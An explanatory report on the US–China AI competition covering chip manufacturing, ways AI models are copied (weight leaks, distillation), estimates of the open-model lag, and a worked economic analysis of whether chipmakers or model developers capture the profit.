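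TSMC planned to start installing equipment in its second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026 and in its third in September 2027. The second is due to begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). By then, TSMC will have been selling 2-nanometre chips for more than a year. The company broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has not announced an opening date. It has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) says this will pay for at least six fabs, as well as packaging plants and a research centre.

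American fabs for older kinds of chips cost about 10 percent more to build than Taiwanese ones and up to 35 percent more to run, even with subsidies, according to Haver Analytics. TSMC's profits in Arizona suggest that customers will pay enough for advanced chips to cover such a difference. Haver Analytics also notes that TSMC keeps its leading research and pilot production in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona fabs protect customers against an earthquake or a blockade and give the American government some influence over production, but they do not give Nvidia a second supplier.

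Samsung and Intel could compete to make Nvidia's top accelerators, but neither has taken that work from TSMC. Intel's newest process, 18A, delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Ahmad and Wagner found that the wires in Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor are further apart than the minimum 18A allows, because Intel chose larger and faster cells.

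Japan is trying to build an advanced chip manufacturing industry almost from nothing. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with government backing, licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM and opened a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025, with the goal of volume production in 2027. The licence gave Rapidus a description of an advanced process, which is what a thief would want to steal, but the company still has to raise its yield and persuade chip designers to use the process.

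### China without EUV

No customer in China has received an EUV machine from ASML, so SMIC has to use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times as long. SMIC gets finer patterns through multi-patterning. The fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving the film on each side as twice as many lines. Doing this again gives four times as many, so lines printed 128 nanometres apart end up 32 nanometres apart. Each repetition adds steps, cost and chances for the layers to be misaligned.

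SMIC has taken this method surprisingly far. Ahmad and Wagner found that its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, which uses EUV but is several generations old. The smallest wires in the SMIC chip are even closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake, but the comparison is misleading because Intel has moved its power wires to the back and does not need to pack the front so tightly. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that N+3 still falls well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

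The gap is much wider in energy use. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 percent more work than the fastest core in Huawei's phone chip while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Apple's better designs explain part of this difference. The comparison comes from phones, but power is also a major cost in data centres.

SMIC's yield and volume are hard to establish. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B accelerators in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Not all of these came from Chinese fabs. Blablová and Rahman also cite an estimate that TSMC unknowingly made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei, which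 ordered them through shell companies. Huawei's accelerator count therefore overstates what SMIC could produce at the time.

Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly since then. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 91 percent of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma Jingjing, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Huawei has moved up the launch of its Ascend 960DT accelerator by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma Tong, 2026).

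Memory has been the bigger success. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT took in 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter, seven times as much as a year earlier. The shortage had driven up prices, so its production grew by much less than its revenue. Still, CXMT's chief executive said that its three fabs were getting fuller and their yields were rising, both of which lower a newcomer's costs. A shortage helps a newcomer through this stage because customers will buy from a supplier they would otherwise avoid. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory alongside Samsung's in Huawei's phones. But ordinary phone memory is easier to make than the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators.

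### What could lower the barriers

One way around the EUV shortage would be to make AI chips in older fabs. Dwarkesh Patel suggested reviving 7-nanometre production, since these chips are perhaps only a few times slower than new ones. Dylan Patel replied that such figures leave out the time spent moving data. A large model runs on many chips at once. Data can move at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and a tenth of that between racks. With weaker chips, more of the data has to take the slower routes. For example, he said Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, even though they do arithmetic only two or three times as fast.

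Nvidia made both on the same generation of process, so the example is weaker than it looks. It shows the value of better connections, which a company with older fabs can also improve. Huawei is doing this by packaging several chips together, and plans to stack layers of transistors. By 2031 it hopes to reach 295 million transistors for every square millimetre the stack covers. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD accelerator reaches 460 million in 2026 by the same measure.

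SMIC can also make its transistors smaller without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips, and the one after that could come close to Intel's 18A, at a much higher cost. The Chinese government has also directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong. A private company would normally guard that knowledge, so China may develop several advanced foundries faster than a free market would.

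Memory makers hope to reduce their need for EUV by stacking memory cells vertically, which would produce more memory from each exposure. Dylan Patel expects this around the end of the decade or early in the next. Some companies are trying to use particle accelerators as light sources for lithography, but he thinks it very unlikely that anything simple and easy to scale will replace EUV by 2030.

China's own EUV machine is the most serious threat to ASML's monopoly. The government wants the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Potkin that 2030 was more realistic. Dylan Patel also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. If China takes as long, it will reach mass production between 2033 and 2037, though it could be quicker because it has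 a finished machine to imitate. Patel is more confident about DUV machines and expects China to be making perhaps 100 a year without foreign parts by 2030, compared with the several hundred a year ASML already makes.

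## How are AI models copied, and what does a copy leave behind?

China will probably need until the 2030s to mass-produce its own EUV machines, but its developers have been matching leading American models in less than a year. A developer can catch up by downloading published weights, stealing secret ones, training on another model's answers, or working out independently how the leaders built their models.

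### Downloading published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets everything the model can do. The download finishes within hours, and the recipient pays only for the accelerators to run the model. They can also adapt it with some extra training, known as fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

The American company Cursor claimed to have trained its own model for programmers, Composer 2, but had fine-tuned Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, as Graylin recounts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He also counts more than 180,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

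Developers can delay or restrict this kind of copying. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights during two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot's licence for K3 lets companies use the model internally but requires some businesses that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on.

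### Stealing secret weights

A thief gets the same kind of file, and the main obstacle is the developer's security. Someone who steals ASML's drawings still faces years of engineering, whereas a stolen model works as well as the original once it is running on enough accelerators. A thief can also take a model that the developer has never released, which outsiders cannot imitate from its answers because they cannot query it.

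In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. This is the best-known leak of weights, and it did not involve a break-in. Graylin mentions more recent reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then restricted to selected users, and that the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had leaked. Neither incident was a theft of weights, because using a model does not reveal its weights and Claude Code is a separate program that uses the model.

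A company that stole weights might struggle to sell them openly, because the owner could recognise its model's answers and sue. A government that wanted the model for its own use would not have this problem.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, the copier sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The copier gets only the behaviour that its questions bring out, such as how to set out a proof or repair a program, while the original model's weights stay with their owner.

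The data can be cheap. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, give the price of one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, as $25 per million tokens of output. At that price:

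4 billion tokens × $25 per million = $100,000

100 billion tokens × $25 per million = $2.5 million

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A copier still needs a capable model of its own to train, and the result depends heavily on that model. Epoch AI compares R1 with several Qwen models trained on R1's answers. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

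From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a developer's compute needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Developers can make their models harder to distill by closing suspicious accounts or offering their best models only to selected customers. Even a copier with full access has to do some of the training itself, because reasoning models improve largely by attempting problems and learning from which attempts succeed.

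### Rediscovering the method

A developer can also learn from a rival just by seeing that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without fully explaining its training. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

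Ideas spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. They cost little to obtain, but the copier must pay for its own training run and for experiments to find which version of an idea works. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would fall behind during its own training, which might take three months. The leaders can learn from the followers too, especially Chinese developers, who usually publish detailed papers with their models.

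### The dispute over distillation

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has distilled a rival's model or rediscovered its methods. In 2026, accusations of distillation became a dispute between governments. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3.

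In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) broadened the charge in a joint advisory that named six companies and called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

China rejected the claims about Moonshot and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). It also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation was common throughout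 the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and widely used, but objects to competitors doing it with fraudulent accounts and against its terms of service. Graylin replies that most developers distil one another's models, and that Chinese developers are easier to catch. American developers run their models on their own servers and can see who uses them, but someone who downloads a Chinese model can distil it without leaving its developer a record.

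Anthropic's figures are specific enough to make it likely that the campaigns happened, but how much they contributed is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies also mistakenly list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until 29 September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

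*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers made a similar complaint about Kimi K3, pointing to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some drew attention to the model's technical innovations. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concludes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected are about 0.3 percent of what DeepSeek used to pre-train its larger V4 model. This comparison makes "core" sound too strong, but it does not settle the question, because a small amount of good data can matter a lot in post-training.

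American developers could lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models if their rivals depend on distillation. Restrictions would help much less if those rivals mostly rediscover methods for themselves.

### How many months behind?

The usual way to measure the lag between open and closed models is to take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method and finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. This method makes open models look closer than they usually are, because it measures the gap just after a new release has narrowed it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already scoring 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2.

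Small differences in score can also change the lag by months. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on an index that combines many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But the margin of error for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, and GPT-5, released more than eight months before K2.6, also scored within that range.

Graylin gives one of the lowest estimates, a gap of two to three months between Chinese and American frontier models. He cites the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter as evidence of Chinese progress, but popularity there depends on price as well as ability. Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models are close to his figure, at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

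The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, putting the model about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5.

CAISI treats models like students taking the same exam. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

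*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

It then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American developers to lead, but its method guards against some obvious biases. It chose its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's technical paper also puts V4 three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. So for this model, even the developer estimates a longer gap than Graylin does.

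Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close most of the gap with the leading US models in July 2026. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents K3's arrival ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink.

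But tests of those abilities support Amodei's view that the gap was substantial. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best models were able to run code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

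GLM-5.3 showed a similar split a month later. Z.ai reported scores of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability, according to Ruberry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in this area.

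All these figures count from the date a model went on sale. The economist Noah Smith points out in his newsletter Noahpinion that Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January 2026 and was using it internally in February, but released a preview only in April. A rival that matches a model on the market may still be several months behind the developer's internal models.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
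|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Chinese and American frontier | 2–3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed, overall | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed, overall | 4 |
| DeepSeek, reported by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3–6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | 8 |

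The lag has not shrunk steadily. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 a month later.

### Why test scores and real work disagree

That analysis also shows why the estimates differ so much. Open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to the kinds of problem they know it will face. They also choose which results to publish.

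Some tests have become too easy to show differences between the best models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1. An average that includes several easy tests will make such models look closer in ability than a programmer would find them.

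Real work also tends to take many steps, which magnifies small differences. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent. If a single mistake ruins the job, the first will complete a 32-step job 72 percent of the time (0.99³²) and the second 38 percent (0.97³²). Models can notice and correct some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect. Still, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the second result weaker because it had fewer such simulations.

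For routine work, test scores can instead exaggerate the difference between models. If two models both summarise an email well enough, a buyer has no reason to care that one is better at mathematics. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models were capable enough for many everyday tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. A model with older abilities can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

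### What a copy lacks

Copying a model does not give a company the compute to serve customers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Chip shortages limit how many people a follower can serve, and a later section covers how far they also explain the lag.

A company that copies a model does not get the next version either. Weights come without the original training data or the records of failed experiments, so Cursor could adapt Kimi K2.5 much more easily than it could have built a successor. Cursor can wait for Moonshot to publish another model, but Moonshot does not have to publish one. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

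A more capable model does not always attract more users. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in 2025, more capable than earlier open-weight models, but a month after release it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage. Leading and following companies also differ much more in revenue than in test scores. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in all of 2025, while Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

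Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that the leaders can keep their customers. A company can switch models by changing a setting in its software, and they argue that it usually keeps the data it used to fine-tune the old one. Their argument is persuasive for simple uses, where a program sends text to a model and receives text back. It is less persuasive for an agent that employees have spent months fitting into their work, because they have to check that a replacement behaves reliably.

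There is a similar disagreement about usage data. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes a cycle in which people doing serious work expose a model's failures, the developer trains on them, and the better model attracts more such work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that corporate contracts usually prevent developers from training on customers' data. They accept that the cycle may work in programming, where Gradient Flow sees a large American advantage that does not appear to be shrinking.

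Copies are easier to trust in some ways. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. But the bank becomes responsible for security and for fixing what goes wrong, and it may worry about how the developer trained the model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, though relatively uncensored in English.

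### How long a lead lasts

The independent tests from 2026 suggest that open-weight models catch up with leading closed models in about four to eight months. Catching up may take longer on long, difficult work, but customers may not need to wait at all for models that can do routine work.

A lead of this length can still be valuable, because the developer can sell the better model until others match it. Suppose a model costs $600 million to develop and loses all its advantage after six months. The developer then needs to earn $100 million a month above its running costs to recover the development cost. If the lead lasted only two months, the developer would need $300 million a month.

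The developer can also renew its lead. If it releases a better model every three months and rivals take six months to match each one, its newest model is always at least three months from being matched. But the developer has to keep paying for new models, and if it stops, rivals will catch up within months.

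## Who should profit when one layer is easy to copy and the other is not?

AI developers whose rivals catch up within months face the same problem as many earlier inventors, who saw most of the money from their inventions go to someone else. Economists had a theory of who gets that money long before chatbots existed.

### Inventors who lost out

In 1973 the British company EMI began selling the CAT scanner in the United States. The machine combined X-rays and a computer to show cross-sections of the body. It was a major advance in radiology, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. By then the company had lost the market to Technicare and General Electric, and another company had to rescue EMI.

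*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, economist David Teece's revision of his 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, uses EMI's CT scanner as its main example. Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a complicated machine, and EMI could not provide them. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, so they lacked only the technology, which was easy to copy.

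Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the same events but blame the race itself, because EMI spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead. EMI was also unlucky that in 1977 the American government began requiring approval for purchases of expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as the competitors arrived.

Teece's theory starts with how hard an invention is to copy, which depends on the law and on how much of the knowledge someone could write down. Coca-Cola has kept its syrup formula secret, but nobody could stop the spread of the simplex algorithm, a published method for solving optimisation problems. Teece then considers what else a seller needs, such as factories, distributors or repair shops, which he calls complementary assets. Some are generic. Running shoes can be made with mostly ordinary equipment, so a company that invents one can choose among many factories. Other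 assets are specialised, meaning they suit one kind of product and are expensive to build.

Teece concludes that if an invention is easy to copy and one company has a complete monopoly over a specialised asset, that company could take all the profit. The inventor and the imitators all need the asset, and they bid against one another for it until they have no profit left. Teece thought such monopolies were rare.

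AI looks like one of the rare cases in which one layer, the models, is easy to copy and the other, the chips, is not, but the two layers depend on each other. Nvidia's accelerators would lose most of their value if there were no models to run on them. TSMC is less exposed than Nvidia because its fabs can also make phone processors.

Teece (2018) added in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that digital businesses often have weak protection against copying. Pioneers of technologies that spread through the whole economy typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. The paper mentioned that AI might eventually become one of these technologies.

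Teece also applied the theory to countries. He warned in the 1980s that the United States could not rely on designing products while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan manufactured them, because most of the profit would go to the manufacturers. Nvidia, which leaves manufacturing to TSMC, has shown that a designer can still keep much of the profit when its design is also hard to replace.

### Making the other product cheap

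Companies can also try to change which product is scarce. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", as the former Microsoft programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). They want many competitors to sell interchangeable versions of the complement at close to cost. Netscape, for example, gave away its web browser in 1994 in the hope of selling more server software. *Laws of Tech* suggests that Spolsky got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

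By this reasoning, a chip company wants cheap models and a model developer wants cheap chips. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reaches the second conclusion using a mathematical model of a developer whose customers adapt its AI to their own products. In this model, cheaper compute raises the developer's profit but can lower its customers' profits, because they compete with one another.

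### Three theses about AI

Garicano and Saa-Requejo apply this kind of reasoning to AI in three theses:

1. Competition between models will stay intense, because customers can switch easily and open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge.
2. The supply of chips is concentrated and will probably remain so.
3. In most organisations, a lack of intelligence is not what holds work back.

They conclude that profit will go to hardware suppliers and to businesses that learn to use AI well, rather than to model developers. This is a weaker claim than saying the profit must go to chipmakers.

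Garicano and Saa-Requejo illustrate the third thesis with a tax authority that wants to detect fraud. Existing models can pick out suspicious returns, but officials must justify every decision legally and defend it on appeal, so a better model helps only a little. They also point to American hospitals. From 2009, the government spent $27 billion digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. If most work is like this, the scarce complement is a well-run organisation, which neither a chip company nor a model developer can sell.

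The evidence for the first thesis is mixed. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that a popular Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They argue that the cheaper model limits the price of the more expensive one. But if customers regarded the two as close substitutes, Anthropic could hardly have charged 22 times as much. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *AI Value Capture*, where they found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at $4, put very little pressure on the price of Opus.

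The OECD found that prices had fallen sharply for every kind of use, including programming. Costs have fallen too, so the lower prices do not prove that competition has reduced profits. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's GB300 system can produce about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100, while each chip costs about 70 percent more to own and run. The chip cost per token therefore fell by about 90 percent, and a developer could have cut its price by the same percentage without reducing its margin.

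Other economists, including Vipra and Korinek (2023) in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected one company to monopolize the market for the best models. They reasoned that training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little, so the largest developer would have the lowest average cost. They expected intense competition only among models behind the frontier, and they were right about those models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept up with one another at the frontier, according to Narayanan and Kapur in *Up the Stack*. A shortage of chips also weakens the case for a monopoly, because no developer can get enough of them to serve everyone.

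### A worked example

A small example makes it easier to see where the profit goes. Suppose people buy *Q* units of an AI service at a price *P*, and demand is

*P* = 100 − *Q*

At a price of 60, for instance, they buy 40 units. Each unit needs one chip, which costs 20 to make, and there are no other costs. The chip seller chooses its price, *w*, before the model companies choose theirs.

Suppose first that anyone can copy the model perfectly but only one company sells chips. If a model company charges more than the price of a chip, a rival can charge slightly less and take all its customers. They undercut one another until the service costs exactly as much as the chip. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling access to models comes unusually close to it. The chip seller in effect sets the price that users pay, so its profit is

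(*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)

The chip seller's profit is highest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100. It earns 40 on each of 40 chips, or 1,600, and the model companies earn nothing.

If instead one company has a model that nobody can copy and many companies sell the same chip, competition pushes the chip price down to 20. The model owner charges users 60 and earns the whole profit of 1,600.

If chips and models both had many sellers, the service would cost 20, people would buy 80 units and nobody would make a profit. Copying models therefore enriches chip companies only if chips have few sellers.

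#### Two monopolies

Now suppose there is one chip seller and one model owner. The model owner treats the chip price as its cost and charges halfway between *w* and 100. It therefore sells (100 − *w*)/2 units, and the chip seller's profit is

(*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2

The best chip price is still 60, but users now pay 80 and buy only 20 units. The chip seller earns 40 × 20 = 800 and the model owner earns 20 × 20 = 400. Together they make 1,200, less than the 1,600 that a single company would make, because each adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

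Economists call this double marginalisation and usually credit the idea to Joseph Spengler's 1950 work, but *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces it to Antoine Augustin Cournot. In 1838 Cournot considered two monopolists, one selling copper and the other zinc, whose customers needed both metals to make brass. He assumed that the two set their prices at the same time. If the chip seller and the model owner did the same, each would earn about 711. In the example, the chip seller earns twice as much as the model owner because it commits to a price first, and the model owner then has to accept a smaller margin.

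MIT Sloan's *Lecture Note on Double Marginalization* recommends a different contract, in which the supplier sells at cost and charges a fixed fee. If the chip seller charged 20 per chip plus a fee of 1,000, the model owner would sell 40 units at 60 each and keep a profit of 600. Both companies would earn more than before, and users would pay less.

The real supply chain has more than two near-monopolies. With *n* of them setting prices one after another, Linnemer's formula gives a final price of

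60 + 40 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹)

If a foundry, a chip designer and a model owner each had a monopoly, users would pay 90 per unit and buy only 10 units. The foundry would earn 400, the designer 200 and the model owner 100. So a company that makes chips can reduce the others' profits by charging too much.

#### A slightly worse copy

Imitators usually offer something a little worse than the original. Suppose many companies offer a copy that every user values at 10 less. They sell it for the price of a chip, *w*, so the owner of the original can charge at most *w* + 10. Users then buy 90 − *w* units, and the chip seller does best by charging 55. It earns 35 × 35 = 1,225, while the model owner earns 10 × 35 = 350. However valuable AI is to users, the owner's markup over the chip price can't exceed the extra value users place on its model over the copies.

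A larger lead over the copies earns the model owner more, but only up to a point. If users valued the copy at 20 less, the chip seller would charge 50, and the model owner would earn 20 on each of 30 sales, or 600. This is more than the 400 it would earn without any imitators, because the chip price is lower when there are imitators. A model owner without imitators passes on only half of any increase in the chip price to users, but one that already charges the most it can without losing users to the copies passes on all of it. The chip seller would therefore lose more sales by raising its price, so it keeps the price lower.

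#### Scarce chips at a low price

Finally, suppose that only 30 chips exist and their seller charges 30 each. A sole model owner would like to sell 35 units at that chip price, but with only 30 chips available, it charges users 70 and earns 40 × 30 = 1,200. The chip seller earns 10 × 30 = 300. It could have made 800 by charging 60 and selling only 20 chips.

The 1,200 profit would exist even if the model were easy to copy. If many companies had the same model and shared the 30 chips, users would still bid the price up to 70, and each company would earn 40 per chip. No company would have a reason to undercut the others, because it would have no spare chips to serve their customers. The profit comes from being able to buy chips for less than they are worth. If a cloud company bought the chips and rented them out at the market rate, the profit would go to the cloud company instead of the model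 developers.

| Situation | Chip price | Price to users | Units sold | Chip profit | Model profit | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copies, one chip seller | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| One model, many chip sellers | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Perfect copies, many chip sellers | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |
| One model, one chip seller | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
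| Copy worth 10 less, one chip seller | 55 | 65 | 35 | 1,225 | 350 | 612.5 |
| One model, 30 chips sold at 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 300 | 1,200 | 450 |

Users' gain is the difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay. This gain is by far the largest when both layers are competitive.

If both layers in the table start as monopolies, perfect copies of the model would raise the chip seller's profit by 800, and a competitive chip market would raise the model owner's profit by 1,200. Chip companies therefore have a reason to release free models, and model developers have a stronger reason to find new chip suppliers.

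The example with scarce chips resembles what Nishball and colleagues described in May 2026. Memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, but TSMC and Nvidia had hardly raised theirs in response to the boom in demand. Nvidia's new Rubin system cost $38.10 per watt of capacity, up from $37.40 for its predecessor, although its performance per watt was more than twice as high. Nishball and colleagues call TSMC's restraint a strategic error. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think both companies are helping the market grow so they can earn more from it later.

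Garicano and Saa-Requejo also write that the profits from the shortage are going to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that chips are worth far more than customers pay for them under the contracts, since a customer who pays 30 for a chip worth 70 keeps the difference.

### Power from an input that costs almost nothing

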